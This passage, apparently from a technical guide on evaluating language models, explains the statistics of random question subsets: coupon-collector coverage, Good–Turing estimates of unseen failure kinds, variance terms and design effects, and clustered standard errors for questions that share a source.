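For a fixed number of answers, larger subsets cover slightly more of the corpus because a question cannot repeat within a session. With 2,500 answers in total, 500 sessions of five questions leave 3.3 questions unasked on average, 50 sessions of 50 leave 2.6, and 25 sessions of 100 leave 1.9.

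### The coupon collector

In probability theory, this is the *coupon collector's problem*. Each cereal box contains one of n different coupons at random, and the problem is to find how many boxes it takes to collect them all. The average is n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which for 500 coupons is about 3,396 boxes.

A session is like a box of 50 different coupons. In *On a Conjecture on Uniform Group Drawings in the Coupon Collector Problem*, Berend and Sher (2025) give bounds on the average number of boxes needed to collect every coupon. In the running example, these bounds give an average of between 64.5 and 65.5 sessions, or roughly 3,250 questions. Many of those sessions are needed to reach the last few questions. When only one question is missing, each session has a 0.1 chance of including it, so finding it takes ten more sessions on average.

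Berend and Sher also show that drawing every possible subset with equal probability isn't the fastest way to complete the collection. If the evaluator splits the corpus into ten fixed blocks and picks one at random for each session, covering the corpus takes 29.3 sessions on average, compared with ten when rotating through the blocks.

An evaluator can also stop sampling early and ask the remaining questions individually. *The collector's problem with group drawings* (Stadje, 1990) derives the best strategy for a collector who can buy the missing coupons one by one at the end, at a higher price per coupon than in a group. Querying a language model one question at a time usually costs no more than querying it in groups, so an evaluator who wants complete coverage after fifty sessions can just ask the two or three missing questions. Those answers should be left out of the pooled score, since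 the evaluator chose the questions because earlier sessions had missed them.

### How many answers each question gets

A question counts as covered whether it has one answer or ten. In the running example, the number of answers per question follows a *binomial distribution*, the distribution of the number of successes in 50 independent tries, each with a 0.1 chance of success. Its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 2.1.

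| Answers to a question after 50 sessions | Expected number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 39 |
| 3 to 7 | 383 |
| 8 or 9 | 49 |
| 10 or more | 12 |

This matters when an evaluator wants to draw conclusions about individual questions, such as which ones the model always fails. Suppose all questions are equally hard and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right. After fifty sessions with fresh draws, about five questions will have only wrong answers, and roughly three of those will have been asked only once. With rotation, every question has five answers, and the expected number of questions with five wrong answers is 0.16. A list of "questions the model cannot do" from fresh draws would therefore consist partly of questions that happened to be asked only a few times.

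Five answers is also a small sample, because a model that gets a question right 70% of the time has about a one in six chance of getting it right all five times.

Getting several answers to every question takes many more sessions than getting one. Schilling and Henze (2021), in *Two poisson limit theorems for the coupon collector's problem with group drawings*, extend the Poisson result to coupons drawn fewer than a chosen number of times. For the running example, the approximation gives 112 sessions for a 95% chance that every question has at least two answers, and 171 for at least five.

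### Combinations of questions

Which questions have appeared together matters mainly when a session is one conversation, because an earlier question can then affect a later answer. Two given questions share a session with probability

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{N(N-1)} = \frac{50 \times 49}{500 \times 499} = 0.0098$$

After 50 sessions, the chance that two given questions have appeared in the same session at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0098)^50, or about 39%. So although over 99% of the questions have been asked, about 76,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs have not appeared together. Better planning would not help much. One session contains 1,225 pairs, so 50 sessions could cover at most 49% of the total even if no pair repeated. With random draws, reaching an expected 95% of pairs takes 304 sessions.

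Coverage is even lower if order matters. The chance that question A comes before question B in at least one of the fifty sessions is about 22%. The chance that a given set of three questions appears together in at least one session, in any order, is under 5%.

### Topics

Subjects are much easier to cover than questions. With 20 subjects of 25 questions each, one random subset of 50 misses a given subject with a probability of about 6.7%, and three sessions together cover all 20 subjects more than 99% of the time. Those three sessions include only about 27% of the questions, so "all 20 subjects covered" is a very weak claim.

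When topics differ in size, the smallest one largely determines how long it takes to see them all. Ferrante and Frigo (2012), in *A note on the coupon - collector's problem with multiple arrivals and the random sampling*, calculate this for a population with four types of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 members, drawn two at a time. Seeing every type takes 81.5 draws on average, and seeing the rarest type alone takes 80.7. Similarly, if a corpus has only one question on drug interactions, that topic is as likely to be missed as any one question. A quota fixes this for topics the evaluator has labelled, but no number of sessions will cover a topic that has no questions in the corpus.

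### Behaviours and the Good–Turing estimate

An evaluator may also want to know whether the sessions have revealed everything the model does, for example every kind of mistake it makes. The coverage formula cannot answer this because it needs N, and nobody has a list of all the possible mistakes. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which I. J. Good published in 1953, gets round the problem by using the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

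$$P(\text{next observation is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen once. Suppose an evaluator reads 40 wrong answers and sorts them into nine kinds of mistake. Five kinds appear 15, 10, 6, 3 and 2 times, and the other four appear once each. The estimated chance that the next wrong answer shows a new kind of mistake is 4/40, or 10%.

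Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the logic as leaving out one observation at a time. Each of the 40 answers takes a turn as the "next" one, and it counts as new if its kind does not appear among the other 39. Four of the 40 answers, or 10%, would have been new.

This differs from the share of kinds already found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies these methods from ecology to software testing, distinguishes the two. To estimate the total number of kinds, the evaluator can add f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)) to the number observed, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. The result tends to be low. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to estimate how many useful prompt fragments its search has not yet found. In the example, the formula adds 4 × 3/(2 × 2) = 3 kinds, for a total of at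 least 12. The evaluator has therefore found at most about three-quarters of the kinds, but those kinds account for an estimated 90% of wrong answers.

The estimate can be rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates an error bound that holds for independent samples, whatever the underlying frequencies are. With 2,500 observations, the bound puts the estimate within about 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. With 40 observations, the margin is 83 points, which is too wide to be useful. These margins are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller.

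### When the observations depend on each other

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that observations are independent, and it can be badly wrong when they aren't. Pananjady and colleagues describe a "sticky" process that usually repeats its last result. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of mistake, but each answer has a 90% chance of repeating the previous mistake. A hundred answers will include about 11 kinds, leaving 99% unseen. Because most kinds appear in runs, very few appear exactly once, and the estimate of the unseen share averages about 1%.

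A model that repeats an error throughout a conversation would have this effect. The evaluator can deal with it by counting sessions instead of answers. If four kinds of mistake each appeared in only one of 50 independent sessions, no matter how many times within that session, the next session should add about 4/50 = 0.08 new kinds on average.

Repeating questions can make the estimated chance of a new kind of mistake too low for questions outside the corpus. Suppose the model always fails the same 100 of the 500 questions, each in a different way. After fifty sessions, nearly all of these mistakes have appeared several times, and only about three have appeared once. Dividing those three by the 2,500 answers gives an estimate of about 0.1%, which is right for another answer to a question from this corpus. For a new question of the same sort, the chance is about 20%. The evaluator can estimate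 this by counting each question once and dividing the 100 mistakes that occur on only one question by the 500 questions. This method assumes that the corpus is a random sample of the wider body of questions, which repeating the same questions cannot test.

Spangher and colleagues give a similar caveat that their figures estimate what their particular search methods have not yet drawn, not what any method could find.

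### What counts as new, and when to stop

The result also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts behaviours. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied Good–Turing methods to data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding sensor tilt made 44, and adding movement intensity made 78. The estimated share of situations with too little data went up, even though the recordings were the same. Similarly, if an evaluator sorts wrong answers into broad categories such as "arithmetic error", new categories will soon stop appearing, but with categories as narrow as "arithmetic error in a problem about trains", they may keep appearing for a long time. The evaluator should fix the categories before looking at the estimate.

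Checking the estimate after every session and stopping as soon as it looks low enough creates another bias, because luck can temporarily lower it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimate with an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester checks it. The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new failure is below some threshold. Each session without a new failure increases the winnings, each new failure reduces them, and the tester stops when the winnings are large enough to count as strong evidence.

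One study tested an upper bound on the chance that a session would show a new failure by resampling about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 categories. The chance began at around 15%, and it took 3,045 sessions on average to certify with 95% confidence that it had fallen below 10%. Letting an AI judge label most sessions reduced the number that needed a definitive label from 3,045 to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943. Fifty sessions would have been far too few for these agents. The bound also treats all failures alike, so testing can stop before a rare failure with severe consequences has appeared.

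### What a coverage claim may say

The formulas are for planning. After the run, the evaluator can count the questions in the session record and report the actual coverage, for example, "The 50 sessions included 497 of the 500 questions at least once and 444 at least three times." If the questions shared a conversation, the report can also give the share of question pairs that appeared together. A claim about kinds of behaviour needs to be accompanied by the list of categories and the Good–Turing estimate, and the report should state whether the estimate counts answers, sessions or questions.

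Coverage should count only questions with a scored answer. In LADDER, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 914 readable answers out of 2,500. If that study had used fresh random draws and the unreadable answers had occurred at random, about 78 of its 500 questions would have had no scored answer. Coverage would be 84%, even though the model would have been asked more than 99% of the questions.

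## How precise the average is when questions recur

By the fiftieth session of the running example, most questions have come up several times. Answers to the same question tend to agree, so the 2,500 answers give much less evidence about questions in general than 2,500 independent observations would, though they can give more evidence about the corpus itself.

### The variance, term by term

Write the score on question i in session s as

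$$y_{is} = p_i + b_s + e_{is}$$

where $p_i$ is the model's expected score on the question, $b_s$ is a shift that affects every answer in the session, and $e_{is}$ is the chance variation in that one answer. Their variances are the question variance $V_q$, the session variance $V_s$ and the answer variance $V_a$. The pooled score is the average of all mS answers. If the draws, the shifts and the chance variation are independent of each other, each adds its own term to the variance of that average.

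Chance variation is new in every answer, so it averages out over all of them and contributes $V_a/(mS)$.

A session shift averages out more slowly because all 50 answers in a session share it. The run contains only 50 separate shifts, which contribute $V_s/S$ to the variance of the average. If the shifts were typically 5 points, this term would be 0.05²/50 = 0.00005. Dividing by the total of 2,500 answers instead would understate it by a factor of 50.

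The remaining term comes from which questions each session happens to include. If the m questions in a subset were independent draws, their average would have a variance of about $V_q/m$. But a question cannot appear twice in a subset, so drawing a hard one leaves a slightly easier corpus for the rest of the draw. A subset containing all N questions would always have the same average, with no variance at all. For that to hold, any two questions in a subset must have a covariance of $-V_q/N$. (Here $V_q$ is the usual variance with N − 1 in the denominator, so a single draw has variance $V_q(N-1)/N$.) The variance of the subset's average is then

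$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\,\frac{N-1}{N}V_q - m(m-1)\frac{V_q}{N}\right] = \left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)\frac{V_q}{m}$$

This is a standard result in survey sampling, and Chan (2015) gives it in the same form in *Simple random sample*. The factor 1 − m/N is the *finite-population correction*. *The Standard Errors of Various Test Statistics When the Items Are Sampled*, a 1953 report from the American testing organisation ETS, addresses the same problem in educational testing. It derives the standard error of one examinee's score when every form of the test draws its items from a common pool.

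Each session draws afresh from the full corpus, so the draws are independent between sessions and their contribution shrinks by a factor of S. The variance of the pooled score as an estimate of the corpus average is

$$\text{Var}_{\text{corpus}} = \left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)\frac{V_q}{mS} + \frac{V_s}{S} + \frac{V_a}{mS}$$

For the population average there is one more source of error, the choice of the corpus itself. If its N questions are a random draw from a much larger body, this adds $V_q/N$:

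$$\text{Var}_{\text{population}} = \text{Var}_{\text{corpus}} + \frac{V_q}{N}$$

The added term does not contain S. More sessions reduce everything else towards zero, but they leave this floor where it is.

### The running example in numbers

Suppose the question variance is 0.15, the answer variance is 0.05 and the session variance is 0. With right-or-wrong scoring, the question and answer variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average score, so these figures fit a model that averages about 72%, not the 80% of the earlier examples. The two standard errors are

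$$\text{SE}_{\text{corpus}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.05}{2500}} = 0.0086$$

$$\text{SE}_{\text{population}} = \sqrt{0.000074 + \frac{0.15}{500}} = 0.0193$$

or 0.86 and 1.93 percentage points. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent gives √(0.20/2500), or 0.89 points. That would be the right standard error for the population average if the model had answered 2,500 different questions once each.

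The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. For the population average it is 0.20/0.000374, or about 535. The table shows how it changes as sessions accumulate, with standard errors in points.

| Sessions | Answers | SE, corpus average | SE, population average | SE, answers treated as independent | Effective sample size for the population |
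|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6.08 | 6.32 | 6.32 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 2.72 | 3.22 | 2.83 | 192 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.00 | 299 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.86 | 1.93 | 0.89 | 535 |
| 500 | 25,000 | 0.27 | 1.75 | 0.28 | 651 |
| 5,000 | 250,000 | 0.09 | 1.73 | 0.09 | 665 |

After one session, the ordinary formula is exactly right for the population average because no question has come up twice, but it becomes inaccurate as questions recur. By the fiftieth session, a 95% interval based on 0.89 points would contain the population average only about 64% of the time. This percentage is the *interval coverage rate*, which is unrelated to corpus coverage. With 5,000 sessions, the interval would be a tenth as wide and would almost never contain the population average.

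In this example, the effective sample size cannot exceed 667, however many sessions are run. Enlarging the corpus helps much more than adding sessions. With 1,000 questions and the same 50 sessions of 50, the standard error for the population average would be 1.51 points, lower than any number of sessions could achieve with 500 questions.

The pooled figure of 0.89 is almost right for the corpus average, but only because each session draws a small share of the corpus. The two formulas differ by the finite-population correction, which here multiplies the question variance by 0.9. The correction matters more when a draw takes much of its pool. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) predicted how much the spread of scores grows when an evaluator takes the same number of problems from fewer templates or code repositories, and checked this against repeated draws from real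 results. Most predictions came within a few per cent of the measured spread. Without the finite-population terms, the predictions were off by 13–21% on a set of school mathematics problems and by 25–35% on a set of software tasks. Some of the mathematics draws used 30 of the 40 templates available at one level of difficulty.

### Rotation

With five full cycles of rotation, the draw adds no error to the corpus average, and only the answer variance remains:

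$$\text{SE}_{\text{corpus}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05}{2500}} = 0.0045$$

This is 0.45 points, about half the figure for fresh draws from the same number of answers. Fresh draws would need 185 sessions to match it. The pooled formula still gives 0.89 points because it doesn't account for how the evaluator chose the questions, so its interval is twice as wide as it should be.

Rotation does much less for the population average, where the standard error falls only from 1.93 to 1.79 points. What gain there is comes from spreading the answers evenly. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that answers to the same question have in common, here 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. If every question has R answers, treating them all as independent understates the variance by a factor of

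$$1 + (R-1)\rho$$

which is the *design effect*. With five answers each, it is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, and the effective sample size is 2,500/4 = 625. With fresh draws, the questions that happen to come up most often supply more of the total. An answer picked at random then shares its question with 4.9 others on average, instead of 4. This raises the design effect to 4.675, which gives the effective sample size of 535.

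An evaluator who has already used fresh draws can recover most of rotation's advantage by averaging the answers to each question first, then averaging those results across questions. Every question then counts equally, however often it came up. In the example, this lowers the standard error of the corpus average from 0.86 to about 0.52 points.

### Measurements on coding problems

The example's variances are invented but close to measured ones. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Every model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, and the site's judge accepted or rejected every program. The main results use the more detailed prompt and leave out two models whose settings differed from the rest. Across the other 14, the median intraclass correlation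 was 0.744, with a range from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, these models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

Zhou and colleagues compared the confidence interval from pooling all 495 answers with the correct intervals for claims about new problems and about the 99 problems in the test. For the median model, the pooled interval was too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the 99 in the test. GPT-4.1, for example, passed 59.6% of its attempts. Its pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, while the correct width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for these 99. In simulated data resembling three of the models, the pooled 95% intervals contained the average for the whole population of problems in only 60–72% of datasets, and the average for the problems in the test in practically all of them.

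With the wider intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the table of 16 models were too close to separate at the 95% level, including all the neighbours in the top three. This was true even though the researchers compared the models on the same problems, which usually makes differences easier to detect. One of the 12 pairs was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus, which scored 69.1% and 63.6%. The published variances imply a standard error of about 1.6 points for that gap on the 99 problems themselves, so Flash-Lite's lead on those problems is well beyond what chance would explain, but it may not hold on others.

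Their design is *crossed*, meaning that every model answers every problem the same number of times, as in complete rotation. No draw takes place between repetitions, so question variance adds nothing to the error in the corpus average, and the pooled interval is about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. With fresh random draws, differences between subsets bring most of the question variance back into the error, so halving the pooled interval would overstate the precision. For the population average, which includes new questions, the pooled interval is too narrow in their design and slightly more so with fresh draws. In the running example, it is too narrow by a factor of 2.16 with fresh draws, compared with 2.0 under rotation.

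### How far repetition can narrow an interval

In a crossed design with R answers per question and no session variance, the variance for the population average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_q + \frac{V_a}{R}\right)$$

Going from one answer per question to infinitely many reduces the variance of the average by a factor of $1 + V_a/V_q$, which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. Its median in their data was 1.34. The width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition could narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%. The limit was 23% for the most variable model, Gemini 3 Flash, and 2% for the steadiest, Qwen-Turbo. How many repeats are worthwhile also depends on what a new question costs.

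How much repetition can help depends on the test. Most of these problems were either easy for a model or far too hard, so repetition could remove little answer variance. The researchers also used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words), and they took the newest problems, which are not a random sample of programming problems in general.

Miller considers a hypothetical test at the other extreme, in which the model's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, so the intraclass correlation is only one-third. With K answers per question, the variance of the average falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value for one answer. The table compares this with the result for the running example's variances, assuming every question gets the same number of answers.

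| Answers per question | Variance reduction, Miller's example | Interval narrower by | Variance reduction, running example | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 18% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 6 | 5/9 | 33% | 21% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 2/3 | 42% | 25% | 13% |

In both cases, six answers per question provide most of the precision that repetition can add to the population average. By contrast, the standard error of the corpus average keeps falling without limit, in proportion to 1/√K, if every question gets the same number of answers.

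On some tests, the evaluator can remove answer variance without repeating questions. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and no reasoning first, the evaluator can use the probability the model gives to the correct letter as the score. Miller points out that one pass then gives the same precision as unlimited repetition. This does not work when the model reasons at length before answering, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning it has just produced.

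Scores from an AI judge can vary more than pass-or-fail results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examines two language models that graded answers to 29 questions over 50 trials. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in their scores, and the judges' inconsistency on the same question accounted for the other 44.7%. With that split, repeating the questions without limit could narrow an interval for new questions by about 26%.

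Repetition can also help much more with a comparison between two models than with either model's own score. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so when both take the same questions, much of the question variance cancels out of the difference between their scores, but the chance variation in their answers does not. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this answer variance is usually larger than the question variance that remains. In its worked example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models near 50% accuracy had to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant when each answered every problem once. Averaging over many answers reduced this to 2–4 points.

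### Estimating the variances

An evaluator needs repeated answers to the same question to find out which of these situations applies. If the model answers each question only once, a wrong answer could mean that it always fails the question or that it was unlucky this time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, makes the same point about separating a model's particular weaknesses from chance. In the running example, recurrence provides these repeated answers, with about 483 of the 500 questions answered at least twice after fifty sessions.

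The calculation is simplest under rotation, where every question has five answers:

1. For each question, find the share $\hat{p}$ of correct answers and calculate $\frac{5}{4}\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$. This gives 0.20 for a question with four correct answers out of five and 0 for one with five out of five.
2. Average these values over all the questions to estimate the answer variance.
3. Calculate the variance of the 500 shares, then subtract a fifth of the answer variance, because chance in the answers also spreads the shares out.

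If the answer variance comes to 0.05 and the shares have a variance of 0.16, the question variance is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15.

Two or three answers per question are enough for a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation. Zhou and colleagues estimated it from half of their problems and compared the result with the value from the other half. With two or three answers per problem, the average difference was about 0.1. With all five answers, it was still 0.08, mainly because the halves contained different problems.

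The evaluator can get a valid interval for the population average without separating the variances. To find the standard error, the evaluator treats each question's average as one observation and divides the standard deviation of these averages by the square root of the number of questions. Under rotation, this gives √(0.16/500), or 1.79 points, as before. NIST notes that such an interval is valid for generalized accuracy even with one answer per question, and that more answers make it more precise. The interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes question variance, which does not affect a fixed set.

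Repeated answers also show which questions a model gets right only some of the time. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen measure each prompt's difficulty by the share of answers that are correct, and map the results to help find faulty questions.

### Why not lower the temperature?

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce answer variance, unless the aim is to study the model at that lower temperature. The method is appealing because a model at temperature zero always picks the most probable next word, so in principle it gives the same answer every time and the evaluator doesn't have to average over repeats.

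He gives the example of a true-or-false test that the model answers with one word. At a temperature of 1, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 0, it always answers a question correctly if that chance was above one-half and always incorrectly if it was below. The answer variance disappears, but the question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one answer per question is 1/4 at both temperatures, so an evaluator who asks each question once gains nothing from lowering the temperature. An evaluator who planned to ask each question several times is worse off, because repeats could have reduced the answer variance but can't reduce the question variance that replaced it.

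The average can change too. Suppose the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between one-third and 1, so that it averages 66.7% at a temperature of 1. Three-quarters of the questions have a chance above one-half, so at a temperature of zero the model scores 75%. The question variance also rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The evaluator gets a steadier score, but the model behaves differently at zero than at the normal setting people will use.

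Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, show the same trade-off in real comparisons between models. Answer variance was larger than question variance at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but their total was similar. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the noise without changing the expected score. Fixing the random seed also leaves the expected score unchanged, but Wang calls it brittle because it works only while the model stays exactly the same.

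## Questions that share a source

The calculations so far treat the 500 questions in the corpus as independent draws from a wider body of questions. Many corpora don't fit that description, because their makers write five questions on one passage, translate one problem into ten languages, take dozens of programming tasks from one code repository, or make twenty variants of a template by changing the names and numbers. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong. Five questions on one passage therefore give less evidence about new passages than five questions on five different passages, even if the evaluator asks each question only once.

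*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) studies which solution a model chooses when a problem has several. One of its problem sets is an extreme case, with 24 problems made up of eight relabelled copies of each of three problems.

Shared sources make the estimate of the population average less certain, but they don't affect the estimate of the corpus average. The error from drawing questions at random from a fixed list doesn't depend on what the questions have in common. In the running example, the standard error of the corpus average is still 0.86 points.

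### The design effect for related questions

Suppose the corpus has 100 passages with five questions each, and a model answers every question once. It gets all five right on 60 passages, four right on 20 passages and one right on the last 20. That makes 400 correct answers, or 80%, and the ordinary formula gives a standard error of √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points.

The intraclass correlation measures how far questions on the same passage succeed or fail together. A right answer lies 0.2 above the mean and a wrong one 0.8 below it. Multiplying the two deviations gives 0.04 for a pair of right answers, −0.16 for a mixed pair and 0.64 for a pair of wrong ones. Each passage has ten pairs, so there are 1,000 in all:

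| Right answers on the passage | Passages | Sum of products per passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 | 24 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 × 0.04 − 4 × 0.16 = −0.4 | −8 |
| 1 | 20 | 6 × 0.64 − 4 × 0.16 = 3.2 | 64 |

The average product is 80/1,000 = 0.08. Dividing by the variance of 0.16 gives an intraclass correlation of 0.5. With k questions per source, the design effect is

$$1 + (k-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$$

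The 500 questions give about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the standard error rises by a factor of √3, to 3.1 points. The formula is the same as for repeated answers to one question, with the passage in place of the question. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys and notes that even a design effect of 1.5 makes an interval about 22.5% wider.

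Writing more questions per passage soon adds little. The k questions from one source are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, a hundred questions on one passage are worth slightly less than two independent questions.

If the expected scores in the running example have the same correlation of 0.5 within passages, the variance from the choice of corpus triples from 0.0003 to 0.0009. After fifty sessions, the standard error for the population average is then 3.1 points instead of 1.93, and the 2,500 answers are equivalent to about 205 independent observations instead of 535. Adding more sessions cannot reduce the standard error below 3.0 points.

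### Clustered standard errors

Real sources differ in size, and their questions are not all equally alike. The *clustered standard error* allows for both. For each source, the evaluator adds up the deviations of its scores from the overall mean and squares the sum. The evaluator then adds these squares over all the sources, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions n:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{i \in c}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\right)^2}$$

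Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question i from source c, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall mean. If the questions in a source tend to fail together, their deviations add up and the squared sum is large, while the deviations of unrelated questions partly cancel. In the passage example the sums are 1, 0 and −3, so the squares add up to 60 × 1 + 20 × 9 = 240, and √240/500 is again 3.1 points.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each school mathematics problem in ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

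| Test | Questions | Sources | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives much less precise results. The MGSM ratio corresponds to an intraclass correlation of 0.28, so translations of a problem are far from duplicates, at least for these models.

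Instead of using Miller's formula, some researchers fit a mixed model with a separate effect for each source. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches. The mixed model assumes that questions are equally correlated within every source. Miller's formula estimates the correlations from the data, so it is safer when some passages have nearly identical questions and others don't.

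A reported intraclass correlation is worth checking against the spread between sources. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on 5,180 questions about faults in industrial equipment, all generated from 118 rules. It reports a correlation of about 0.90 within rules, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130. With a correlation that high, models would get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right on most rules, but only 7.3% of rule-model pairs are at exactly 0% or 100%. The paper's intervals are 3.2 times as wide when calculated from one average per rule as when calculated from individual questions, which implies a design effect of about 10, a correlation near 0.2 and an effective sample of about 500. That is still only a tenth of the number of questions, so treating them as independent would overstate the precision of the results. The p-value for the difference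 between the top two models is 0.15 if the questions are treated as independent and 0.51 if the models are compared rule by rule.

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few sources or when one source dominates. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) say no minimum number of clusters is always safe. The number needed depends on how alike the clusters are, so even 200 can be too few, though 20 is sometimes enough. In one simulation they describe, one cluster holds half of all observations, and tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time give one nearly 50% of the time, even with 201 clusters. Very small clusters do little harm but also add little, so 25 passages with many questions each and 15 with one question each behave like 25 passages.

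### The same number of questions from fewer sources

Qiu measured the effect of drawing a fixed number of problems from fewer and fewer sources. The first test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates. A small mathematics model attempted twenty variants of each of 250 templates, 64 times each. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 problems, always with the same mix of difficulty, and recorded how much the score varied from draw to draw. The coverage rates in the table show how often the intervals contained the model's average score over the whole pool.

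| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage rate, ordinary interval | Coverage rate, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval missed the true value about half the time. Its width stayed near 13.5 points in every row because the ordinary formula uses a sample size of 100 regardless of which templates the problems come from. Differences between templates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how often the model solved each variant.

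The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems and drew 40 tasks at a time. For a typical system, repositories accounted for only 3.4% of the variance. Even this small correlation matters when each repository supplies 20 tasks. Taking the 40 tasks from two repositories instead of drawing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so they gave about as much precision as 26 random tasks. The repositories' share of the variance fell to 1.2% after Qiu allowed for difficulty, so much of it came from some repositories having harder tasks.

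Qiu predicted this loss from *pilot* data, meaning results from other questions or earlier systems. For GSM-Symbolic, the pilot covered 15 original questions that did not appear in the data used to check the predictions. With the pilot's intraclass correlation of 0.74, the textbook design effect predicts that ten templates will give 2.77 times the spread of 100 templates. The measured ratio was higher, at 3.52, because the draw of 100 templates used so much of the pool that its spread was unusually small. Applying the finite-population correction for each pool raised the prediction to 3.49. These are typical values over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

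On SWE-bench, the correction has the opposite effect and lowers the predicted ratio. For two repositories of 20 tasks, it reduced the prediction from 1.56 to 1.27, close to the measured 1.25. The pilot data came from ten earlier systems, but using only three worked almost as well. Individual systems vary a good deal, so the prediction is for a typical system.

### Why resampling fails with few sources

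A common way to get an interval for related questions is to repeatedly draw whole sources at random from the results, with replacement, and recalculate the score each time. This works well with 50 templates and less well with ten, as the last column of the GSM-Symbolic table shows. On SWE-bench, the intervals' coverage rate was 0.91 with eight repositories, 0.82 with four, 0.53 with two and zero with one.

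With one repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks and gives the same score, so the interval has no width. With two, half of the resamples contain one repository twice, and the other half reproduce the original score. For G sources of equal size, the variance between resamples is on average (G − 1)/G of the correct value, or half when G is 2. With two repositories, the variance also depends heavily on which two are drawn, because two with similar scores produce a narrow interval however much the other ten differ.

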